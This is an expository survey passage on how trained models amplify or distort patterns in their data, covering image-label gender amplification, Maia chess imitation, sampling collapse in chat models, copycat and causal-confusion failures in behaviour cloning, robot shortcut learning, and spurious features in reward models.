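Early evidence that trained models magnify patterns in their data came from systems that choose the most likely option. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied a program that labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training images but 16% in the program's labels for new images. Measured from an even split, the exaggeration ratio is 2.

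Across 212 activities, the program amplified the gender imbalance in its training images by an average of 5 percentage points, though only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. The average was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the training examples. Some individual shifts were large. For example, men made up 40% of the people serving food or drink in the training images but 12% in the program's labels.

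The program chose the highest-scoring combination of labels for each image, which could explain much of the excess. If a photograph leaves the cook's gender unclear, and two thirds of cooks in training were women, the best single guess is a woman every time. The scores might also have been wrong. Averaging the program's probability that the cook is a man over all the cooking images, instead of counting its top choices, could separate these explanations. An average near 33% would mean that the scores were right and the excess came from how the program chose labels.

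Zhao and colleagues corrected the program's choices without retraining it. They required the share of men in each activity's labels to stay within 5 points of its share in the training images. The correction labels the whole set of images, lowers the scores of label combinations that break the requirement, and repeats this up to 100 times. It reduced the average amplification on the test images from 4.2 points to 2.5, while accuracy fell only from 24.14% to 24.01%. But the share of men among the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, and most of the activities that broke the 5-point requirement still broke it afterwards. The method also relies on new images having the same proportions as the training images, so if the real proportions changed, it would push the labels towards the old ones.

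Wang and Russakovsky later criticized the influential metric used in the original study for ignoring base rates. Hall and colleagues' later experiments suggest that ease of recognition is another cause, so choosing the most likely label is probably not the whole explanation.

### Chess programs that play the likeliest human move

Chess offers a cleaner case of imitation because the target is a recorded human decision. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that each learned from 12 million online games between players in a narrow band of ratings. Maia plays the move its network gives the highest probability. The best version matched human moves almost 53% of the time, while the best conventional engine in the comparison reached 46%. *Maia-2* (2024) combined the skill levels in one model and raised accuracy by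 almost 2 percentage points.

A model can match individual moves well and still get the overall rates wrong. Suppose 30% of weak players and 10% of strong players make a certain blunder, and the rest find the right move. Models that always choose each group's most common move will play the right move for both, so the blunder and the difference between the groups disappear. Maia's versions for the weakest and strongest groups chose the same move in 65% of positions. That is consistent with this effect, but weak and strong players also agree on many moves.

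*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia had a preference for captures and checks relative to Leela, a strong engine that learned by playing against itself. Human players have a known, conspicuous bias towards such aggressive moves. Without the rate in human games, the comparison can't show whether Maia copies this bias faithfully or exaggerates it. People also tend to overlook backward moves, but Maia was no more reluctant than Leela to play them, so it does not seem to reproduce every human bias.

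Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, came closer to comparing distributions. They adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Fischer and Tal, and compared the kinds of moves each copy made with those its target made. Their measure runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

| Comparison with the player's training games | Average divergence | Moves matched |
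|---|---|---|
| The same player's other games | 0.046 | – |
| Maia-2 | 0.159 | 45.0% |
| Maia-2 adapted to the player | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| Adapted Maia-2 with a search of possible continuations | 0.101 | 26.3% |

The version with search matched far fewer moves, but its distribution was closer to the player's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that search may just have spread the moves out, which would lower the divergence without capturing anyone's style. The remaining gap of 0.101 is substantial, since it equals the smallest divergence they found between two different players.

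None of this shows that the copies exaggerate. Divergence measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so a copy of Tal that attacked too rarely could score the same as one that attacked too often. Every version also played a single selected move in each position instead of sampling from Maia-2's probabilities. Sampling moves and counting captures, checks and blunders would show how much of the gap comes from how the move is selected.

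### Distributions that a model can describe but not sample from

Lowering the temperature doesn't change the policy itself, so raising it back to 1 restores the original proportions. This doesn't work if the policy has already collapsed. In July 2026, Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, to produce one answer with probability 70% and another with probability 30% (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*). At a temperature of 1, it gave the first answer in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it gave the second answer in all 200, so the instruction only determined which answer appeared every time.

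The same model, GPT-4o, could describe the distributions it failed to sample from. Across five tasks, single answers collected over many calls had an average total variation distance of 0.52 from the target. When the model stated the probabilities in one reply, the distance was 0.03. It was also 0.03 for lists of 20 answers, but the answers in a list were not independent draws. The model put them in nearly the same order each time, and for a fair coin it mostly alternated heads and tails. Asking for a list of one answer failed just as ordinary sampling did.

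Changing the temperature cannot fix this because the gap between the options is too large. On the 70/30 task, the two answers' natural log probabilities differed by 14.75, which means odds of about 2.5 million to one. At a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, the odds would still be about 1,600 to one. Restoring 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17. A target with three options would need about 7 to get the ratio of the top two right, and one with five options would need more than 50, so no single setting would work for all three. Temperatures this high would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens almost as likely as the intended answers.

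Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Across three pairs of models compared before and after this training, the average distance from the target rose from about 0.20 to between 0.34 and 0.54. In OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage, it rose from 0.24 to 0.32 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.44 after the later stages, which include preference training. But a version of another model that was further trained on code, without instruction tuning, was slightly better than the original.

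When supervised fine-tuning reduces variety, it is probably because the target has changed. That would not contradict the argument about the loss, even though supervised fine-tuning is likelihood training. Example answers for assistants usually give one good reply to each question, so a model that copies them well will learn to settle on one reply. Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiments support this explanation, because more fine-tuning restored variety once the examples came from the population the model was supposed to imitate.

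The collapse is more severe in some models than in others. GPT-5.4, one of five other models that Jang and colleagues tested, gave the more common answer 77% of the time in one run of the 70/30 task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it every time. But GPT-5.4 chose one number 46% of the time when it should have picked evenly among five. The safest way to get random choices in the right proportions is to ask the model for the probabilities and sample from them with an ordinary random-number generator. This only works if the stated probabilities are accurate. On 100 real survey questions, a single description of the probabilities was closer to the human answers than simulated respondents were, with an average distance of 0.22 against 0.46.

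### Averaging two habits

Training can also make habits disappear by averaging them. Driving and robot systems often output a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, and engineers may train them to minimise squared error, the average squared difference between the copy's action and the demonstrator's. Suppose a driver leaves 1 metre when she passes a cyclist on 70% of occasions and 2 metres on the other 30%, and nothing in the recording predicts which she will do. A copy that always leaves a metres has an average squared error of

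0.7 × (1 − a)² + 0.3 × (2 − a)²

which is lowest at a = 1.3, the average of her distances. The copy therefore always leaves 1.3 metres, a distance that she never chooses. Its average distance is exactly right, so the exaggeration ratio for the average is 1, but the rates of close passes and wide passes have both fallen to zero. The robot that reaches between a cup's handle and its rim fails for the same reason.

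This is compatible with the likelihood argument, because that argument requires a policy that can represent the target's behaviour. Minimising squared error is equivalent to maximum likelihood for a policy that describes actions with a single bell curve of fixed width. Such a curve has only one peak, so it can't represent the driver's two habits. Letting the network learn the width too doesn't solve the problem. The best-fitting curve is centred on 1.3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.46, and only about a fifth of its draws fall within 10 centimetres of either distance she actually uses.

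Policies that can represent several peaks avoid the averaging. One kind divides the range of distances into intervals and predicts a probability for each, much as a language model does for tokens. Another, a mixture model, outputs several bell curves with a weight for each. Trained on enough recordings, it can learn one narrow curve near 1 metre with a weight of 0.7 and another near 2 metres with a weight of 0.3.

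Diffusion policies start from a random action and remove the noise in small steps. Each step uses squared error, but averages only over actions consistent with the current noisy one. Once the noisy action is clearly nearer to 2 metres than to 1, that average is close to 2, so different random starts lead to different habits. In all these methods, the policy also has to keep the same distance for a whole manoeuvre. If it drew a new distance ten times a second, the car would weave between the two. Engineers can prevent this by having the policy predict a sequence of actions at once.

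Whether the mixture model keeps the driver's proportions still depends on how its output is chosen. If it samples a curve in proportion to the weights, it reproduces her 70/30 split. If it always uses the curve with the larger weight, it leaves 1 metre every time and exaggerates her more common habit. If it outputs the average of the whole distribution, it again leaves 1.3 metres.

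## Driving and robot policies that lean on the easiest cue

A policy can match recorded behaviour almost perfectly and still fail once it takes control. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds, then drives for 30 seconds after it turns green. At ten decisions a second, the recording contains 300 decisions to brake followed by 300 to accelerate. A policy that just repeats the driver's previous action gets 599 of the 600 decisions right, or 99.8%. A policy that responds to the light but misclassifies it in 1% of frames scores 99%. The first policy looks better on held-out recordings, but at a real red light it never starts moving again, because the previous action it repeats is now its own braking.

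### Learning to repeat the last action

Engineers often give the policy several recent camera frames because a single frame doesn't show how fast the car in front is moving. These frames also show how the policy's own car has been moving, which reveals what the driver just did. She is usually still doing it, so the network can reach a low loss by inferring her last action and predicting it again. Using the traffic light would improve its prediction at only one moment in 600, so training does little to make the network use it.

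Drawing actions at random from the policy's probabilities wouldn't solve the problem. In the recording, a driver who is braking releases the brake at about one decision in 300. A policy that has learned only this rate would reproduce it exactly, but would release the brake at random moments. It would wait an average of 30 seconds after the light turned green, and it would have a 63% chance of driving off during a 30-second red light.

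Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* and measured it in six simulated control tasks, in which a policy moves a body such as a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker. They trained each clone on an expert's demonstrations and gave it observations from the current and previous moments. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a clone repeated itself only as much as its expert did, this network would make similar errors in predicting the clone's actions and the expert's.

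| Task | Error on the expert's actions | Error on the clone's actions | Expert's error divided by clone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.0691 | 0.0066 | 10.5 |
| Hopper | 0.00860 | 0.00107 | 8.0 |
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 | 38.5 |
| Reacher | 0.0000146 | 0.0000032 | 4.6 |
| Walker2d | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 |

The mean squared errors were 3 to 38 times lower for the clones. Part of this gap could arise because the clone outputs one action for each input, which would average out any random variation in the expert's actions. But the clones' behaviour also fits the copycat explanation. Some HalfCheetah clones never moved from rest, and a walker fell over because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent.

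This counts as exaggeration because the expert's actions already tend to resemble the ones before them, and the clone's do so even more. The measured size of the exaggeration depends on the feature. At the traffic light, the driver repeats her previous action 599 times in 600 and the copycat always does. Against a baseline of 50%, the rate for someone who picks a pedal at random, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.003. The delay after the light turns green is more informative. If other drivers take 1 second to move off and she takes 1.5, a copy that takes 3 seconds has a ratio of 4, and a copy that never moves off has no finite ratio.

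The excess appeared in all six tasks, each with its own expert, so it probably reflects a general tendency of cloning from recent history. It is not evidence that clones overstate the differences between experts.

Wen and colleagues also found that clones with a greater excess tended to earn a smaller share of their expert's reward. This correlation is based on only six tasks, and Ant doesn't fit it well. Its clone had the second-largest excess but earned about 75% of the expert's reward. In five of the six tasks, clones given some history (two moments instead of one) earned more reward, although in Hopper the difference was well within the noise.

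Some imitators have the opposite fault and depend too little on their previous actions. Torne and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, report that recent diffusion policies often lose the connection between successive actions. They trained policies to predict past actions as well as future ones, which strengthens the same connection that copycats overuse, and report gains across ten manipulation tasks. A re-test, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), found that policies trained this way did not always improve with a longer history. Some of the original gain came from a separate choice to train the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then freeze it.

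### Rival explanations

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces these failures to policies that treat an effect of the expert's action as its cause. In the paper's example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead. Reward models can make a similar mistake, but when a policy controls the car, its own actions turn the light on and off.

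To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policies' inputs in simple control tasks and Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Every policy reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but the policies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the held-out loss and the score.

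De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Dequan Wang and colleagues' driving results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving the policy the car's past positions improved its predictions of held-out driving, lowering perplexity from 0.989 to 0.834. But when the policy drove the car, its distance score fell from 269 to 145 and its collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49.

A policy can fail this way without seeing any history. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in a driving simulator that took a single image and the car's current speed as input. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary at the next moment, so the policy associates low speed with not accelerating. It stops too often and has trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.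 Removing the speed input would not help, because the policy needs it to judge whether to accelerate or brake. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the mix of recordings. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so new recordings can add repetition faster than variety, and performance can get worse with more data.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. A confounder makes the association in the data differ from what a controlled experiment would show. They found no true confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, because the network could observe all the relevant variables. Ordinary cloning would then recover the expert's policy, given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent that policy.

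In the dashboard example, when the driver first brakes, the pedestrian is in view and the light is still off. A policy that relies on the light gets that moment wrong, so it can't have the lowest possible loss. But such moments are rare, and a network with limited data or capacity may rely on the light anyway.

In Spencer and colleagues' account, a small error then grows into a large one because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. Once a car brakes by mistake, "I was braking" becomes one of its inputs, and it goes on braking. If a cloned policy errs on a fraction ε of its decisions, it can make as many as T²ε errors over T decisions, because a single error can lead to situations that the expert never visited. With ε at 0.1% and 600 decisions, that limit is 360 errors. If the policy always recovered immediately, the expected number would be 0.6.

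These explanations overlap, since each involves a cue that is reliable in the expert's recordings but unreliable once the policy acts, but they differ in what they imply about complete inputs and more data. If Spencer and colleagues are right, ordinary cloning should do well when the inputs include everything the expert used. On the standard versions of the simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations each, their clones earned 97% of the expert's reward for the walker and 92% for the hopper. Wen and colleagues' clones, which couldn't observe velocities directly, earned 24% and 16%. The comparison is rough because the experts and demonstrations also differed, but the difference is in the direction Spencer and colleagues predict.

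They also repeated experiments in which earlier researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results from cloning, and found that it performed reasonably well with better optimisation and different networks. De Haan and colleagues' own finding that some policies caught up when given more demonstrations is consistent with this. On the present evidence, limited data and feedback explain most of these failures without any hidden cause. Gao and colleagues similarly recommend checking data coverage, the length of the history, training choices and the shift at deployment before blaming supervised learning itself.

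The causal diagnosis is stronger when the expert reacts to something the recording leaves out. Suppose the driver brakes because she hears a siren, and the recording has no sound. The policy can't learn to brake for sirens from more silent recordings, and the dashboard light may remain the best available predictor of braking. Spencer and colleagues accept that such a hidden cause would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data.

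Changing one input at a time can show which cue a policy relies on, which poor performance alone can't. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes such a test for drones. On 5,000 held-out frames, a clone's first planned velocity had a median error of 0.02 metres per second, yet the clone completed none of its 60 missions. It crashed in 52% of them and ran out of time in the rest. The researchers also trained a clone without access to the last command. When they replaced its measured velocity with the velocity from another frame, its output moved by 1.17 metres per second, to within 0.21 metres per second of the correct output for that other frame. Hiding the last command had led the clone to copy the measured velocity. Codevilla and colleagues' car relied on its speed similarly, and in principle any quantity that reflects the last action could serve as a substitute.

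### Shortcuts in general-purpose robots

Newer robot policies learn many tasks from camera images and written instructions, using far larger collections of demonstrations, but they still rely on easy cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separately recorded datasets. In a simulator, the researchers instructed three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different dataset.

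Xing and colleagues blame two properties of the collection. Each dataset has little variety, and the datasets barely overlap. A background or camera angle can therefore reveal which dataset an image comes from, and so which tasks are likely. For two datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, they measure the association between viewpoint and task as

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within each dataset. The measure runs from 0, when viewpoint and task are independent, to 1, when each determines the other. With one viewpoint and one task per dataset, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third. The viewpoint still identifies the dataset with certainty, so the shortcut hasn't gone away, but it now settles a smaller part of what the robot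 should do. Overlap attacks the shortcut more directly, because the same viewpoint then occurs with tasks from both datasets.

In simulated experiments with three kinds of policy, either varying the viewpoints more within each dataset or reducing the distance between the datasets raised success on new combinations of viewpoint and task from zero. But when Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on new combinations fell to zero, because the viewpoint again identified the task.

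A test on a real robot arm shows how relying on an easy cue differs from exaggerating it. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, on one task filmed from camera A and another filmed from camera B. When they asked for the second task using camera A's view, the robot performed the first. Camera A had always appeared with the first task in training, so the robot reproduced that association at its original strength but applied it where it no longer held.

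Camera and instruction predicted the task equally well in training, so predictiveness can't explain why the robot followed the camera. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks learn simple, high-variance differences first, and that images differ between datasets more than instructions do. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a network may rely on a cue that is easy to extract even when another cue predicts the right action better. This claim comes from work by Hermann and colleagues (2024) on deep networks in general, so it is less clear how often this happens in robots. The copycat problem can be explained without the stronger claim, because the previous action is both easy to extract and extremely predictive in the recordings.

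### Corrections and what they require

Wen and colleagues compared several corrections on their six tasks, with velocities hidden. The figures are average rewards per episode, and higher is better, even among negative values.

| Method | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone with one moment | 1300 | 275 | 587 | −79 | 363 | −38 |
| Clone with two moments | 1750 | 293 | 565 | −64 | 592 | 820 |
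| Dropout on history | 830 | 223 | 577 | −80 | 283 | 406 |
| Adversary and bottleneck | 2150 | 1086 | 671 | −54 | 1296 | 1250 |
| DAgger, fewer queries | 2090 | 978 | 688 | −52 | 701 | 1080 |
| DAgger, more queries | 2240 | 1120 | 812 | −15 | 2170 | 1270 |
| Expert | 2348 | 1780 | 4963 | −10 | 2428 | 1336 |

DAgger, the standard form of expert relabelling, addresses feedback directly. Engineers let the clone act, ask the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, add those answers to the training data and retrain. If a copycat car sits at a green light, this adds hundreds of examples in which the last action was to brake but the expert would accelerate, so repeating the last action no longer gives a low loss.

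With 1,000 expert queries, DAgger came close to the expert in four of the six tasks, but on Humanoid it remained far behind even with 500,000. DAgger needs an expert who can answer throughout training, and people find it hard to give the right controls for a car that isn't responding to them. *Aero-VPA* reports that DAgger did not remove the drone's shortcut on the expert's own frames. Repeating the last command is almost correct on those frames, so checking whether a correction has worked requires the swap test or actual flights.

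De Haan and colleagues try to use less of the expert's time. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then use expert answers or the reward from trial runs to choose which inputs to hide. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer expert queries than DAgger. However, their method relies on inputs that separate into distinct factors, such as the brake light and the pedestrian. Wen and colleagues could run it on only four of their tasks, and it scored lower than the uncorrected two-moment clone on all four.

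Two later methods relax some of these requirements. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies a system's starting state to work out which inputs to hide, without consulting an expert, and demonstrates this on two simple control systems. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the search over subsets to a simulated two-armed robot and drops the need for separate factors. Without the correction, a robot that had learned to pass a cube between its arms with six irrelevant cubes nearby did much worse when those cubes were removed. The corrected version did substantially better.

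Dropout on history is a simpler method that randomly hides older observations during training so that the policy can't depend on them. Engineers only need to know which inputs carry the misleading cue. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, it did worse than no correction in five of the six tasks. Earlier researchers had developed it for a driving system in which the cue occupied a single input. In Wen and colleagues' tasks, the older observations also contained useful information about velocity, which dropout removed along with the cue.

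Wen and colleagues' method aims to remove only the harmful information about the previous action. One network turns the observations into internal features, and a second chooses an action from them. A third, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the features, and training penalises the first network when the adversary succeeds. A plain adversary would remove too much, because the previous action is usually also the correct current one. The target-conditioned adversary therefore receives the correct current action as well. If the driver is braking now, that alone suggests she was probably braking a moment ago, so the features can still show that braking is correct and only have to hide what else they reveal about the previous action. The full method also adds noise to the features and limits how much information they can carry, which is the "bottleneck" in the table.

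This requires knowing that the previous action is the misleading cue, but no expert queries or trial runs. In Hopper, the version with only the adversary had more than ten times the held-out error of the uncorrected clone (0.00948 against 0.00089) but earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293). Choosing between them by held-out error would therefore have selected the lower-reward policy.

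The full method got higher rewards than the uncorrected clone in all six tasks, but it didn't match the expert's persistence. Its actions were still 1.8 to 5.2 times more predictable than the expert's in four tasks, and less predictable than the expert's in Reacher and Walker2d. Wen and colleagues also report no significant improvement yet on policies that work from images. For their image-based car, Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of when to move, such as a clear road or a green light.

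People's eye movements offer another way to identify relevant inputs. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where players looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and trained policies to concentrate their internal activity on the same parts of the screen. This improved on plain cloning by an average of 13.0% across 15 games, and by 27.1% when the screen also displayed the previous action, which players have no reason to look at. In simulated driving, it improved results by just over 8% on both familiar and new routes. The method needs an eye tracker only while the expert is demonstrating, and in the two games tested it still performed reasonably well with gaze data for just 20% of the demonstrations. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not design it for the copycat problem, where the misleading cue lies in the sequence of frames and there is no single place on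 the screen to ignore.

Collecting more varied data requires neither an expert on call nor special equipment, but someone has to choose the variety carefully. Before any correction, Xing and colleagues' real robot arm succeeded in 20% of trials when they swapped the cameras. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, success rose to 75% and the arm stopped doing the wrong task, even though the new demonstrations included neither swapped combination. Adding computer-generated views of each scene from the other camera instead raised success to 55%.

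Too much synthetic data can also do harm, because it dilutes what the real demonstrations teach. Tong and colleagues measure how coherent the combined dataset is before training, and use that to choose the proportion of synthetic video. They report that this raised robots' success in unfamiliar conditions by more than 54% in tests of π0 and a diffusion policy on tasks such as picking up a toy and folding clothes.

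## Reward models that overweight conspicuous features

Reward models can also rely on easy cues. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, and any property that tends to accompany the better answer helps it predict which one raters chose, even if they never cared about that property. Lists, length and technical vocabulary are likely examples, because a network can detect them without working out whether an answer is correct.

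### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a predicted rate of 50%, a gap of 0.62 gives 65%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training maximises the probability of the raters' recorded choices, so the loss is lowest when the predicted rate matches the real one, as in behaviour cloning. The formula therefore does not by itself exaggerate the raters' taste for lists.

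A reward model can give weight to a feature raters don't care about if it often occurs with one they do. Suppose raters choose the more accurate answer 90% of the time and don't care about lists, and that when only one of two answers has a list, that answer is the more accurate one 70% of the time. The answer with the list then wins 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). A reward model that detects accuracy perfectly should give lists no weight, but one that can't detect it at all should give a list 0.66 points. The second model's prediction that lists win 66% of the time will be correct on new pairs of the same kind. But if the two answers are equally accurate, raters will split evenly and the model will still predict 66%. A model that detects accuracy some of the time should give lists a weight between 0 and 0.66.

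Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call properties like accuracy causal and properties like formatting spurious. They assume that the link between causal properties and people's judgments would hold if the raters and the writers of the answers changed, while the link with spurious properties might not. Under that assumption, the weight on lists could make predictions worse for other raters or writers, even when it improves predictions today.

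### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

Experiments with simulated robots show that a reward model's accuracy can reveal little about what it has learned. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) used three tasks with known reward functions: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers used the known function to label the better movement in each of 52,326 recorded pairs, then trained a network to learn a reward from those labels. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

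| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings, so the learned reward gave speed a slight positive weight, and the robot folded its arm and spun. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a low signed distance to the mouth rather than a short one. A spoon behind the patient's head, where the signed distance is negative, therefore scored better than one at the mouth.

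Both cases can be explained without an exaggerated weight. The association with speed was real, and it became harmful because the robot could spin much faster than anything in the recordings. Speed was also not an especially conspicuous cue. Tien and colleagues' results better fit "salient" in the sense of easy to learn. In the scratching task, more data and a larger network did not produce a successful robot, but performance improved drastically when they gave the network an input that directly indicated a successful scratch.

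Removing irrelevant inputs helped in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the misleading input, the spoon's position, was relevant. Hiding the food from the reward model in one version of the feeding task cut success from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought an empty spoon to the patient's mouth. When Tien and colleagues made the choices noisier, the reward models' accuracy stayed high but performance fell sharply. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

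### What raters respond to

When the raters are human, the true reward function is unknown, so a reward model's weight on lists might be exactly right. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the features that predict people's choices in seven preference datasets. They converted each answer to a numerical embedding and trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the difference between two embeddings using a few active features at a time. A language model then described each feature in words. With about four active features per pair, they could predict people's choices with roughly two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance.

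On LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points after controlling for length. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs, so a model that gives each answer a single score would misrepresent those raters even if it fit the data perfectly.

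Other preferences changed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants. A reward model trained on a mixture may therefore look biased relative to either group of raters because it learned an average. The effects are also correlations. Answers that stressed sustainability lost 34 points in Community Alignment, apparently because the subject was irrelevant to the questions, and a reward model could carry that penalty over to questions where sustainability is relevant.

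Some influences on raters may have little to do with the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress at work could shift raters' choices. They have no data on this yet, but they point out that collecting more votes won't average out a shift in one direction.

### The counterfactual-pair test

Testing whether a reward model overweights a feature requires counterfactual pairs, which are texts that differ only in that feature. Language models can write these pairs, but they tend to change other features too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used film reviews to demonstrate this problem. It added typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel and measured whether a reward model responded to the first letter.

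One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to begin with a vowel again. The errors stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. The method works if rewriting introduces the same side effects in both directions and they don't interact with the feature.

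Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, combined this method with human votes. They tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and followed the same procedure:

1. GPT-4o answers the question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the feature, for instance by making it longer.
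3. GPT-4o rewrites the result to take the feature out again. The versions from steps 2 and 3 form the pair.
4. The reward model scores both versions.
5. Three people each choose the better version or call it a tie, and the majority decides.

Two numbers summarise the results. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with the feature gets the higher score or, for the human comparison, the majority's preference. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated if it favours the feature in different pairs.

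### Where reward models and people differ

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preferences. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The average correlation between the presence of a feature and the choice was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

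The reward models overweighted only some of the features, however. They favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, against 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon in 47.5%, against 20.9%. They favoured vague answers about 61% of the time, also well above the human rate. But they favoured structured answers in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and disagreed with people in only 12.6%. They favoured answers that agreed with the user slightly less often than people, who did so roughly 50% of the time.

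Lists are probably the most conspicuous of the five features, and vagueness one of the least. If reward models generally overweighted whatever people notice, lists should have shown a large excess. Nobody rated how noticeable the features were, and five features are too few to establish a pattern, but these results suggest that conspicuousness is not the explanation.

The low miscalibration for structure is weak evidence of agreement, because two judges who each picked the list in a random 89.5% of pairs would disagree in only 19%. For jargon, independent choices at the observed rates would disagree in about 49% of pairs, and the actual figure was above 50%. For sycophancy, the chance figure is 50% and the actual figure was 40.6%. The reward models were therefore poor at predicting which particular answers people would prefer, even when their overall rates matched people's.

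Large differences in skew need not be exaggeration either. With an even split as the baseline, the exaggeration ratio for length is −0.6, because people mostly chose the shorter version and the reward models mostly favoured the longer one. For jargon, the ratio is about 0.1, because the reward models also disfavoured it, but much less strongly than people did. The opposite signs of the two average correlations are consistent with this. Compared with these raters, the reward models had either gained new preferences or failed to learn existing ones.

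The answer changes if the target is the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. Measured against that figure, the ratio for structure is 2.5, though some of the excess could arise because skew counts top choices rather than predicted probabilities. The training raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the test. The reward models' rate was 47.5%, much closer to the training data. At least part of the measured miscalibration therefore seems to be a difference between two sets of human judgments.

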